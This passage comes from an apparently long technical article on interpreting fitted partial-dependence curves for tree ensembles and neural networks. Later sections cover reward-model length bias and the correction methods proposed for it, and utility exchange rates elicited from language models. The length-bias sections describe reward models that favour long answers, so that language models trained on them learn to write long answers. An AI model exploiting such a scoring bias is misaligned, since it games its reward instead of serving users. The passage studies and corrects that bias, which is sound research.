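The advantage of WOODELF++ is much smaller for a single input. Direct averaging takes about nine seconds per curve (58.5 minutes divided by 397 inputs), which is less than WOODELF++ needs for the whole set. With 100 values, direct averaging would take nearly three minutes per curve. On a dataset of 353 diabetes patients, direct averaging with five values was faster than WOODELF++ even for all ten inputs, taking 0.25 seconds compared with 0.39.

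These algorithms work tree by tree, so they need an output that is a sum over trees. For a boosted classifier, that sum is usually the log-odds. A curve of average probability still requires the whole ensemble's prediction for every altered case, because the conversion to a probability comes after the sum.

None of this transfers directly to a deep network. Liu and colleagues mention that one could train trees on the network's outputs and explain the trees instead, but they warn that the extra approximation brings its own difficulties. The trees learn to copy the network only where there are cases, so elsewhere the curve would describe the trees rather than the network.

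### Steps, slopes and the edge of the data

A tree's prediction changes only when x crosses a threshold in one of its splits, so partial dependence for a tree ensemble is a step function that jumps only at thresholds. Wettenstein and colleagues use these thresholds as the grid. For transaction size in the fraud data, 66 values gave the complete curve, while 100 evenly spaced values missed the exact position of some jumps.

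With this grid, even a very narrow effect shows up. Wettenstein and colleagues imagine a fraud model that gives higher fraud scores to people who leave their salary at a form's default value of 60,000. A thousand evenly spaced values could miss that spike. With a network, a narrow effect can still be missed. If the network uses ReLUs, the curve for each case is made of straight pieces, but the bends are at different values of x for different cases, so there is no short list of values to check.

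Gradient-based curves also don't work on the staircase, because its slope is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. Friedman had to use a substitute for trees for this reason when he defined the importance of inputs through derivatives. DALE, which averages gradients, would return a flat line for any tree ensemble, however strongly x affects the predictions. Ordinary ALE still works because it compares outputs at the two edges of a bin.

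A smooth formula can fit a step function very well. If the steps have equal width and height, a straight line has an R² of 1 − 1/m², where m is the number of steps, which gives 0.96 for five steps and 0.99 for ten. The formula gives the overall trend correctly but misses the jumps at thresholds. If a bank's trees have a large step at an income of 50,000, an applicant who earns 49,900 would gain a lot from earning another 200, but the formula would show almost no change. A report on a tree ensemble should therefore list the largest jumps next to the formula.

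The ends of the curve can mislead even more. The thresholds all lie within the range of the training data, so the curve is flat beyond the outermost ones. Suppose the true effect is ln x, the data run from x = 1 to x = 8, and the trees follow the logarithm closely in that range. If someone computes the curve at x = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, it rises to 2.08 at x = 8 and stays there. A logarithm fitted to these seven points has an R² of only 0.79, and its coefficient is half the correct one, while a saturating formula has an R² above 0.99. Someone comparing the two fits could wrongly conclude that the effect has a ceiling, when the curve levels off only because the training data end at x = 8.

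A ReLU network fails differently, with each individual curve continuing in a straight line beyond its last bend. That line may rise, fall or stay level. The curves of a tanh network eventually level off. In all these cases, the curve beyond the data reflects the type of model, which is one more reason to end the formula where the data end.

### Two models of the same bicycle rentals

scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots* trains a small network and a set of boosted trees on the same data, 1,729 hourly records of bicycle rentals from one year. On the following year, the network has an R² of 0.61 and the trees 0.62. Both models predict more rentals as the temperature rises and fewer as humidity or wind speed rises. But the network's curves are much smoother.

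The test scores are too similar to justify believing one shape over the other. Features that appear in both curves, such as the rise with temperature, are safer to attribute to the data than the steps are. The plots use only 20 grid values for each numerical input, so they can miss some of the trees' smaller steps.

This network's curve would be flat beyond the training data, like that of the trees, rather than showing the straight-line behaviour. This is because the example first converts temperature and the other numerical inputs to quantiles, which gives every value above the training maximum the same quantile. Anyone checking how a network extrapolates has to include how its inputs are prepared.

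The individual curves for the trees differ in ways the average doesn't show. Some are flat at high temperatures, others fall above 35°C, and some drop sharply when humidity exceeds 80%. Retraining the trees in scikit-learn without interactions lowers their R² from 0.62 to 0.38. That is a large loss, though it comes from one dataset and one set of training options.

### Partial dependence errors at high correlation

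The type of model can also affect how closely the computed curve matches the truth. Heiß and colleagues simulated data from x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. The correct partial dependence on x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. With 1,250 training cases, the average squared error of the curve was 0.28 for well-tuned boosted trees and 0.005 for well-tuned splines. The trees' error is considerable, since the correct curve has a variance of about 1.

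Almost all of the trees' error was model bias, so averaging over more training runs would hardly reduce it. More data reduced it only slowly. For curves computed on held-out cases, increasing the total from 1,250 to 10,000 cases lowered the trees' error from 0.30 to 0.18, while the splines' error fell to 0.002.

Trees predict a constant within each leaf, which is a possible cause, though the study did not test it. When x₁ is 2, real cases have an x₂ of around 1.8. Partial dependence also uses the prediction at x₂ = −1, where the correct output is 0.5. A tree with no cases there might put this point in the same leaf as real cases with x₂ near 1, for which the output is about 4.5. A spline model can instead continue the trend it learned nearby.

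Two other results fit this explanation. The trees' error for ALE, which stays close to the data, was only 0.016, compared with 0.002 for the splines. On two functions with independent inputs, the trees and splines had much more similar errors. For the first input, the trees' error was 0.042 and the splines' was 0.026 on one function, and they were 0.040 and 0.043 on the other.

But the spline model also included terms for pairs of inputs, and a smooth pairwise term can represent x₁x₂ almost perfectly. The model may therefore have been more accurate because it suited this function, regardless of how trees behave outside the data. One test would be to use trees that fit a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant. If their error were much lower, flatness would be the likely cause of the original trees' higher error. The result is also weak evidence about deep networks, which the study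 did not include and which can extrapolate in many different ways.

### Boosted additive trees

The simplest boosted additive trees are Friedman's two-leaf trees, each with a single split. Explainable Boosting Machines are a well-known modern version and the tree counterpart of neural additive models. They cycle through the inputs many times, adding a small tree for one input at each step, and can include a limited number of pairs of inputs.

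Most of the difficulties in this section disappear for a purely additive ensemble. The trees that use x split on no other input, so even the weighted pass is exact, however x is correlated with the other inputs. The curve for x is a table with one value per interval between thresholds, and it applies to every case.

How much the restriction reduces accuracy depends on the data. In Friedman's model of shoppers' incomes, one boosting method had an error of 0.60 with two-leaf trees and 0.59 with larger trees, where 1 is the error of the best constant prediction. The additive model's plots therefore leave out very little that a model with larger trees would have used.

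A second dataset gave the opposite result. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals and the type of region they came from. The error was 0.57 with two-leaf trees and 0.43 with six-leaf trees. Gallium and zirconium interacted strongly, since the prediction hardly depended on either when the other was at its lowest. An additive model cannot represent this interaction, and a single curve for gallium from the six-leaf model would average over it.

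Computing that curve exactly and in milliseconds would not make it fit individual cases. If an ensemble learns the earlier function x + 2xz, even its exact partial dependence has a slope of about 1, which fits none of the cases. The fast algorithms can help find the interaction. WOODELF++ computed every interaction value for all 472,432 rows of the fraud data in under five minutes, which its developers estimate would take FastPD 2.9 million years. But those values describe many inputs together and do not turn the average into an accurate curve for each case.

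The default settings can hide the problem. According to *sklearn.inspection.partial dependence*, scikit-learn's reference page for its current function, the weighted pass returns only the average, so individual curves require direct averaging. This seldom takes long for one input. Individual curves for 1,000 cases at 66 thresholds take 66,000 predictions, or about a quarter of a second at the speed scikit-learn reached on the fraud data.

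## What a fitted curve can be said to explain

The first section discussed what a logarithm fitted to house prices might show about averages, single houses, the network's internals and the housing market. Someone might also claim that other networks would learn the same curve. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Predicted prices rise this way on average | The average curve, the cases behind it and the curve fit |
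| The prediction for one particular house would rise this way | That house's individual curve, and knowledge of what else would change with its floor area |
| Networks trained on this task generally learn this curve | Curves from retrained networks |
| Extra floor area raises real prices this way | Causal assumptions or an experiment |
| The network computes a logarithm internally | Experiments on the network's parts |

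The last two claims are independent. Whether a network models the housing market accurately does not depend on whether it computes a logarithm anywhere.

### The average and the single case

Even the claim about the average is causal, but only for the model. Causal claims usually fail because of confounding, where something influences both x and the outcome. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, points out that confounding is not a problem when the outcome is the model's own output, which depends only on the inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows a natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing x while every other input keeps its original value.

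Claims about single cases are often wrong because changing one input would also change others. Suppose a bank's network adds 1 point to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income and 2 points for every year in the current job. An applicant with six years in a job could earn £8,000 more by moving to another company. The individual curve for income shows a gain of 8 points, but the move would also reset the years in the job to zero and remove 12 points, so the score would fall by 4.

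*Causal Dependence Plots* therefore also defines a total dependence plot. To make one, you use a causal model of the inputs to calculate how the other inputs respond to a change in x, then run the network on the updated inputs. For a single applicant, the bank can more simply fill in the whole application as it would look after the move and run the network on that.

Zhao gives an extreme example with two inputs, x and z, each +1 or −1 at random. The model outputs z and ignores x, so every individual curve for x is flat. If x does not affect z in the world, reversing x leaves the output unchanged. But if z is the product of x and another random sign, reversing x also reverses z, and the output changes every time. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so no curve computed from them can show which case holds.

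### Networks retrained on the same task

Comparing the curves of several retrained networks, as earlier sections advised, shows how much one curve depends on a single training run. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, turn this comparison into a confidence band:

1. Draw a random part of the data, train a model on it and compute the curve on the remaining cases.
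2. Repeat this about 15 times with new random draws.
3. At each grid value, calculate the average of the m curves and the variance s² between them.
4. Draw a band around the average:

average ± t · √[(1/m + n₂/n₁) · s²]

Here n₁ is the number of training cases, n₂ is the number of remaining cases, and t is about 2.1 for a 95% band from 15 models. The term n₂/n₁ corrects for the overlap between training sets, because that overlap makes the curves more alike than curves from fresh data would be.

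If each model trains on 63% of the data and the predicted prices at some floor area have a standard deviation of £10,000 between models, the band is about £17,000 either way with the correction and about £5,500 without it. In simulations with linear models, trees and random forests, uncorrected 95% bands contained the correct value in only 33% to 59% of cases, compared with 80% to 98% for corrected ones. Using more than about 20 models hardly narrowed the bands and made them less reliable, because the extra models add no new data.

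The "correct value" in those simulations is the average over all the models the training method might produce, not the truth about the world. The band is also not a range for any single network's curve. Anyone who claims that networks generally learn a feature, such as a levelling-off above 150 square metres, should also count how many of the 15 curves have it.

Molnar and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts heart disease in 918 patients. The curve for age from a single forest had a small bump at around 50. Averaging over 15 forests smoothed the bump, so part of it came from how that one forest was trained. The steep rise at around 55 remained. A formula with an extra parameter for the bump would have fitted the first curve better but described the forests in general less well.

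Equally accurate models can differ even in the direction of an input's effect. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of tree-based model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars. The partial dependence on acceleration was small in all three, but its trend differed between them.

As discussed earlier, such disagreements can arise because test data hardly constrain a model far from real cases, and because correlated inputs can share an effect in different ways. But weak effects are uncertain even without these problems. Suppose x and the noise in the outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, and the true slope is −0.05. An otherwise correct model with a slope of +0.05 has an expected squared error of 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the correct model. On a test set of 200 cases, the model with the wrong sign would have the lower error about a quarter of the time.

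### What retraining shows about the data

Molnar and colleagues also prove when partial dependence is a sound estimate of the process that generated the data. Let f(x, z) be the true average outcome for each combination of inputs. Suppose a training method is unbiased, meaning that its predictions, averaged over all possible training sets, equal f for every combination. Then its partial dependence curves, averaged the same way, equal the partial dependence of f.

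The proof only swaps the order of two averages, one over models and one over cases. The order doesn't change the result, and averaging the models first gives f by assumption.

The assumption is much harder to establish than the proof. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that bias is difficult to test and can come from the choice of model, the selection of inputs or regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). Deep networks usually involve some of these. When inputs are strongly correlated, f may also be undefined for some of the combinations that partial dependence uses.

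Retraining doesn't reveal bias, because the retrained models have the same bias. In their earlier paper on pitfalls, Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear model to data from a curved function with an interaction. Its partial dependence curves were straight lines, and would be straight after any number of retrainings. Less obviously, the large error of Heiß and colleagues' boosted trees on correlated inputs was also mostly model bias. With 1,250 cases, their curves on held-out data had a standard deviation of about 0.11 between training runs but were typically about 0.54 away from the correct curve, so a narrow band around them would have missed the correct curve almost everywhere.

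Agreement between different kinds of model is better evidence than agreement between models of the same kind, because different kinds are less likely to share the same biases. If a smooth network and an ensemble of trees both show price rising with floor area up to 150 square metres, that is stronger evidence for the rise than 30 ensembles of trees showing it.

Some questions about the data require a different curve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask how pupils' expected mathematics grades vary with their Portuguese grades. The conditional mean is the right curve for this, because it averages over pupils who actually have each Portuguese grade. Their curve rises clearly only between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17, and the bands are wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. The curve still shows only an association, so it can't establish that better Portuguese lessons would improve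 pupils' mathematics.

### Causes in the world

Statisticians have a formula, called back-door adjustment, for estimating a causal effect from data without an experiment. It gives the average outcome if someone set x to a certain value for everybody:

average outcome if x is set = average over z of E[Y | x, z]

E[Y | x, z] is the average outcome among cases with those values of x and z. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the formula for partial dependence, with the model's output in place of E[Y | x, z]. A partial dependence curve is therefore an estimate of a causal effect if three premises hold:

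1. The model's output is close to the true average outcome for every combination of x and z that the curve uses.
2. None of the inputs in z is a consequence of x.
3. The inputs in z block every back-door path between x and the outcome.

A back-door path is a chain of causal links between x and the outcome that begins with an arrow into x. For example, rich neighbourhoods may have both larger houses and better schools, and better schools raise prices. This path connects floor area to price even if floor area has no effect on price. Adding neighbourhood wealth or school quality to the inputs blocks this path. If the data contain neither, the path stays open however accurate the network is.

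Adjusting for more inputs can introduce bias. Suppose a school admits pupils for either sporting talent or high grades. Among its pupils, the two will tend to be negatively related, even if they are unrelated among children in general. Adjusting for an input with two separate causes can create a link between those causes in the same way. Zhao and Hastie show a diagram in which adjusting for such an input blocks one back-door path and opens another.

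The outcome can also be a cause of x. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who uses pupils' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimates may be good, but giving a pupil extra points doesn't change how long the pupil studied.

The second premise fails easily, because people who build predictive models tend to include every input that improves the predictions. Suppose each dose of a medicine lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and each point of blood pressure adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a stroke. One dose therefore lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. A perfect network that receives both the dose and the resulting blood pressure will learn that the risk depends only on blood pressure. Its curve for the dose is flat, and a doctor who read that curve as the medicine's effect would conclude that the medicine is useless. If the doses were assigned at random, training a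 network without blood pressure would give the correct answer.

In the Boston housing data, the direct and total effects appear to have opposite signs. House prices tend to be higher in areas further from the city's employment centres. But in a random forest's individual curves, which hold crime and the other attributes fixed, the predicted price falls with distance, and most of the drop occurs very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay for a central location, but that drawbacks of central areas, such as crime, outweigh this benefit. They treat the overall trend as the total effect because the other variables are unlikely to determine where an area is. This is a judgement about Boston, and they acknowledge that their causal assumptions are subjective.

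The premises are more plausible in the analysis of 39,797 online news articles, which assumes that editors decide the emotional tone of the title late, so the article's other features can't be consequences of it. Articles with more extreme titles got up to 30% more shares. The partial dependence curve shows an effect of at most 10%, so most of the raw difference seems to come from other features of the articles. But an editor might write a more dramatic title for a story that seems likely to spread. If the 58 inputs don't capture what the editor noticed, the 10% still includes some confounding.

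*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door conditions. More of the same data therefore can't settle doubts about whether they hold. The paper mentions estimating bounds on an effect as an alternative to a single value. Zhao and Hastie recommend using the curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with an experiment or a carefully designed study. In the Boston housing data, all the individual curves show prices dropping at the same high pollution level, but Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or stands in for something unmeasured.

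### Inputs with no association to the target

An accurate model can depend on an input that has no association with what it predicts. Suppose a network estimates the weight of flour in a bowl from the weight of the full bowl and the weight of the same bowl when empty. The correct formula subtracts the empty weight from the full weight. If people choose bowls without regard to the amount of flour, the empty weight has no association with the target, but the network still has to subtract it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

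The partial dependence on the empty bowl's weight is a straight line with a slope of −1. ALE gives the same slope, because the function is additive. The conditional mean is flat, since heavy bowls contain as much flour on average as light ones.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work this out for a classification task. The target is +1 or −1, the first input is the target plus noise, and the second input is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best possible classifier uses the score

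α[x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂]

where c is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises, and α is a positive constant. The partial dependence on x₂ is therefore a falling line whenever c is positive. The conditional mean for x₂ is exactly 0.

In one of their illustrations, c is 0.8 and the noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5. The weights of the two inputs are then almost equal in size. Using x₂ reduces the classifier's error rate from about 13% to about 3%, although a classifier using x₂ alone would do no better than guessing.

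Wilming and colleagues regard the falling line as a problem. They propose counting an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people tend to assume such an association when a method highlights an input. They worry about a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in a map of the "important" parts of a tissue image. Partial dependence, permutation importance and the usual form of SHAP fail this criterion, while the conditional mean meets it.

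But the falling line correctly describes the model. If someone enters the wrong weight for the empty bowl, the estimate of the flour will be wrong by the same amount, and an auditor who relied on the flat conditional mean would miss this. The conditional mean can also mislead by rising with an input that the network ignores. Wilming and colleagues themselves note that it can misrepresent main effects when inputs interact, a case their analysis leaves out.

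Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model and learning about the world, which resolves most of this dispute. Showing the slope of −1 is an error only if the reader takes it as a fact about flour. A label such as "change in the estimate when only the recorded bowl weight changes" would prevent that mistake better than switching to a curve that hides how the model works.

The causal premises lead to the same conclusion. The second premise fails because the weight of the full bowl is a consequence of the weight of the empty one, so the slope does not estimate how bowls affect flour. In the medicine example, including a consequence of x among the inputs hid a real effect, but here it makes an effect appear where there is none.

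### How the network computes its output

A fitted curve can't show which of several equivalent computations a network uses. If one network multiplied x and z directly and another computed ((x + z)² − (x − z)²)/4, which equals xz, the curves fitted to their outputs would be identical, whatever output scale and sample of cases were used for both.

Networks can perform the same task through different computations, and small networks that learn modular addition are a well-studied example. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles using trigonometric identities.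 To show this, they examined the network's weights and internal activity, and removed parts of the computation to see whether performance suffered.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second method in networks trained on the same kind of task. Both methods place the numbers a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w is a constant. The Clock method multiplies their coordinates in a way that adds the angles. The Pizza method averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint from the centre. For each possible answer c, the two methods give these scores:

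- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give the correct answer the highest score, except where the extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero. Real networks combine several values of w, so a zero for one of them doesn't necessarily matter. With b fixed, a plot of the chosen answer against a is therefore the same for a successful network of either kind. The answer rises by 1 each time a does and returns to 0 after the highest hour.

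The Clock and Pizza methods give different scores. In the Pizza formula, the scores shrink as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint approaches the centre. A curve of scores, unlike a curve of answers, can therefore be evidence against the Clock method. But even a perfect match with the Pizza formula wouldn't prove that a network averages points on a circle, since other computations could give the same scores.

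Likewise, to show that the house-price network computes the fitted logarithm, a researcher would have to find an internal quantity that follows the logarithm of floor area, change it directly, and check that the predicted price changes as expected. Finding the quantity is not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a single unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They also cite experiments in which changing a unit did not affect the prediction as its apparent meaning suggested.

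## Two worked cases from language models

A house-price network receives floor area as a separate number, so researchers can change it and leave the other inputs alone. A language model receives text, and only some features of a text are easy to change separately. Researchers can edit a sum of money in a prompt, but they can't double the length of an answer without changing its content. The first case below concerns length, and the second concerns quantities and delays, which researchers can change by editing one number.

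### Length and the score of a reward model

A reward model is a network that grades answers while a language model is being trained. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. The scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers give the predicted probability that people prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

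The difference between two scores is therefore a log-odds. A single score has no meaning by itself, because adding 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any of the predictions.

A reward model has length bias if its score for an answer depends on the answer's length as well as its quality. If the reward model favours long answers, a language model trained to get high scores from it will learn to write long answers.

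Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs no retraining. They assumed that the score is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they used local regression:

1. Collect many scored answers to many prompts.
2. For a given length, take the answers of similar length, and give more weight to the closest ones.
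3. Fit a straight line of score against length to these answers, and read off its value at the given length.
4. Give less weight to answers far from the fitted values, and repeat the fit several times.
5. Subtract the fitted value from each answer's score.

The lines can have a different slope at every length, so the method does not assume an overall shape. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Subtracting a fixed 0.001 points per character, a common alternative, lowered it only to 0.21. A fixed penalty can be too large for one reward model and too small for another because their scales differ greatly.

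The drop to 0.02 is weak evidence that the correction removed a bias, because the researchers fitted the curve to the same answers they used to measure the correlation. A regression removes the trend from the data it is fitted to, whatever caused that trend. Local regression combined with the fixed penalty also raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, which is better evidence.

They also asked five language models for normal, detailed and concise answers, then measured how much each model's win rate varied with the instructions. For eight reward models, this variation was between 9% and 12% with local regression and between 12% and 38% with the fixed penalty. Varying the instructions comes closer to an experiment on length, although asking for more detail can also improve an answer.

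The correction's main weakness is that it assumes long answers are no better than short ones on average. The fitted curve is a conditional mean, so it includes any real quality that tends to accompany length. Suppose a perfect reward model scores every answer at exactly its quality, and that quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The curve then rises by 0.5 per unit of length. Subtracting it would penalise the longer of two equally good answers, a bias the model did not have before.

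### A line that flattens at 100 tokens

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, whereas several earlier corrections assumed that the score rises in a straight line with length. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly.

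A single straight line would miss this change, and a logarithm would keep rising. Two line segments could describe it with few parameters. Extra length may still matter beyond 100 tokens, even though the curve is flat there. The curve is again an average over different answers to different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may get lower scores.

The researchers trained the small network to maximise the absolute correlation between its output and the score, which also limits what one can read from the curve. Stretching the curve vertically, shifting it up or flipping it upside down does not change that correlation. One can therefore compare the curve's slope before and after 100 tokens, but not tell how many points each token adds. Finding out whether more tokens raise or lower the score requires comparing the curve with the actual scores.

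Zhao and colleagues then used the curve to correct the reward model. They alternated between updating the small network and training the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. These are the accuracies on pairs of answers, for reward models built from two language models. ODIN is an earlier method that assumes a linear relationship:

| Language model | Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
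|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The uncorrected Gemma model did worse than chance on pairs where the better answer was shorter. Correcting its scores with the fitted curve narrowed the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where the better answer was longer from 33 points to 3, with little change in overall accuracy. Language models trained with the corrected scores wrote shorter answers, and a judge that adjusts for length rated them higher.

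These results show that the correction was useful, but they don't confirm the shape of the curve. Besides using a straight line, ODIN differs from the new method by splitting the reward model's output into two parts. A cleaner test would keep the new training procedure and replace the small network with a straight line. Equal accuracy on both kinds of pairs may also be the wrong target because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

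### The same answer at two lengths

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, came closer to changing length alone. They took grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote each correct solution more verbosely, keeping the same final answer, and these versions averaged 477 words.

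A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The table gives these rates for five reward models, along with the correlation between length and score over a large, mixed set of answers from RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Correlation of length and score |
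|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models gave the verbose solutions lower scores, although their scores still rise with length across the mixed set. Someone who fitted a curve to the mixed set would conclude that all five models favour length, and would correct the four newer ones in the wrong direction for these problems.

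The newer models' developers chose their training data partly to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can go too far. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare models trained with and without this choice of data. The correlations also come from many kinds of task, so part of the contrast may be specific to mathematics. Rewriting changes more than length, and a person might reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a simple problem.

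Fein and colleagues also tested a correction inside the network. They averaged the final layer's activity separately for verbose and concise solutions, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed the part of each answer's activity that lies along it. AllenAI's model then preferred the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its result for concise solutions barely changed. DeBERTa's rate for verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill with them had come from their length.

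Unlike a fitted curve, this experiment gives evidence about the network's internals, though it doesn't show how the network computes the effect of length. The same correction raised the correlation for AllenAI's model on the mixed set from 0.37 to 0.44 because it removed a penalty on long answers, so a correction that worked would look like a failure if judged by that correlation alone.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

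Reward models are often used for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the answer the reward model scores highest is selected. The selection depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a correction fitted to answers pooled over many prompts may not help.

Suppose two answers to a simple question have 50 and 100 words and score 2 and 1, while two answers to a hard question have 300 and 350 words and score 5 and 4. On each question, the answer with 50 more words scores 1 point lower. But a line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.5 points per 50 words. Subtracting that line from the scores increases the penalty for 50 extra words from 1 point to about 1.5.

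Reward models are prone to this problem because they are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This training hardly constrains whether the answers to one prompt score higher than the answers to another.

Fein and colleagues tested the local regression of Huang and colleagues in this setting, with 64 answers per prompt and separate prompts for fitting and testing. They used general instructions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval as well as GSM8K problems. The correlations below are average sizes, ignoring sign, over the same five reward models:

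| Measure | No correction | Pooled local regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, correlation within a prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K, correlation within a problem | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K, accuracy of the chosen answer | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The regression reduced the correlation across all the AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037, as it was designed to do. But within a prompt the correlation became slightly stronger on average, and for three of the five models it changed from positive to negative. For the smallest Skywork model it went from 0.09 to −0.23.

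Removing the direction did better on both sets of prompts, but the comparison favours it. For AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated the direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, so this method already compared answers within prompts. The regression could do the same after subtracting each prompt's average score and average length. In the four-answer example, this gives the correct slope of −1 per 50 words. The gain in accuracy also comes almost entirely from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

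None of the three studies measures fidelity directly, but the correlations give a rough idea of it. A correlation of 0.10 means that a linear function of length reproduces about 1% of the variation in score among answers to one prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers magnifies this small effect. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the chosen answer will be about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than average, or 0.7 standard deviations longer with DeBERTa's correlation of 0.30 on GSM8K.

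The most important missing check is to plot score against length for each answer separately. Fein and colleagues compared two lengths, which is enough to find the direction of the effect but not its shape. Someone could rewrite a few hundred answers at six lengths each, keeping the facts the same, then score every version and subtract each answer's average score. The curves would show whether the bend at 100 tokens comes from length or from the prompts that get long answers, and how many answers score higher or lower with extra length.

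### From choices to exchange rates

In the second case, the input of interest is a number in the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or having global poverty fall. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

They then fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

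P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility should each be chosen half the time.

To study quantities, the researchers used outcomes such as N lives saved in a certain country. For each kind of good, they fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

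The exchange rate between two goods comes from asking how many units M of the second have the same utility as N units of the first. Setting a₁ ln N + b₁ equal to a₂ ln M + b₂ and solving for M gives

M = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a₂) · N^(a₁/a₂)

If the slopes a₁ and a₂ are equal, the exponent of N is 1, so M is a fixed multiple of N and the exchange rate is the same at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. For example, slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 with equal intercepts give M = N^1.25. Ten units of the first good then match about 18 of the second, a rate of 1.8, while 1,000 units match about 5,600, a rate of 5.6.

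Different intercepts can even reverse which good appears more valuable:

| Units of the first good | Matching units of the second, equal intercepts | Matching units if the second intercept is 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 2,700 |

In the last column, a unit of the second good is worth more than a unit of the first at quantities below about 20 units, and less at larger quantities. Any single exchange rate for these goods would therefore be correct only at the quantity used to calculate it.

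Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get a rate for each pair, but the rate still depends on the starting quantity. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 and equal intercepts, the geometric mean of the rates in the two directions is 1.7 when both start from 10 units and 4.7 when both start from 1,000.

Their best-known results are single rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About ten lives in the United States matched one life in Japan, and about ten Christian lives matched one atheist life. A reader also needs the two slopes to judge whether such a rate applies to one life, a thousand lives or both.

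### The cut-off for a good fit

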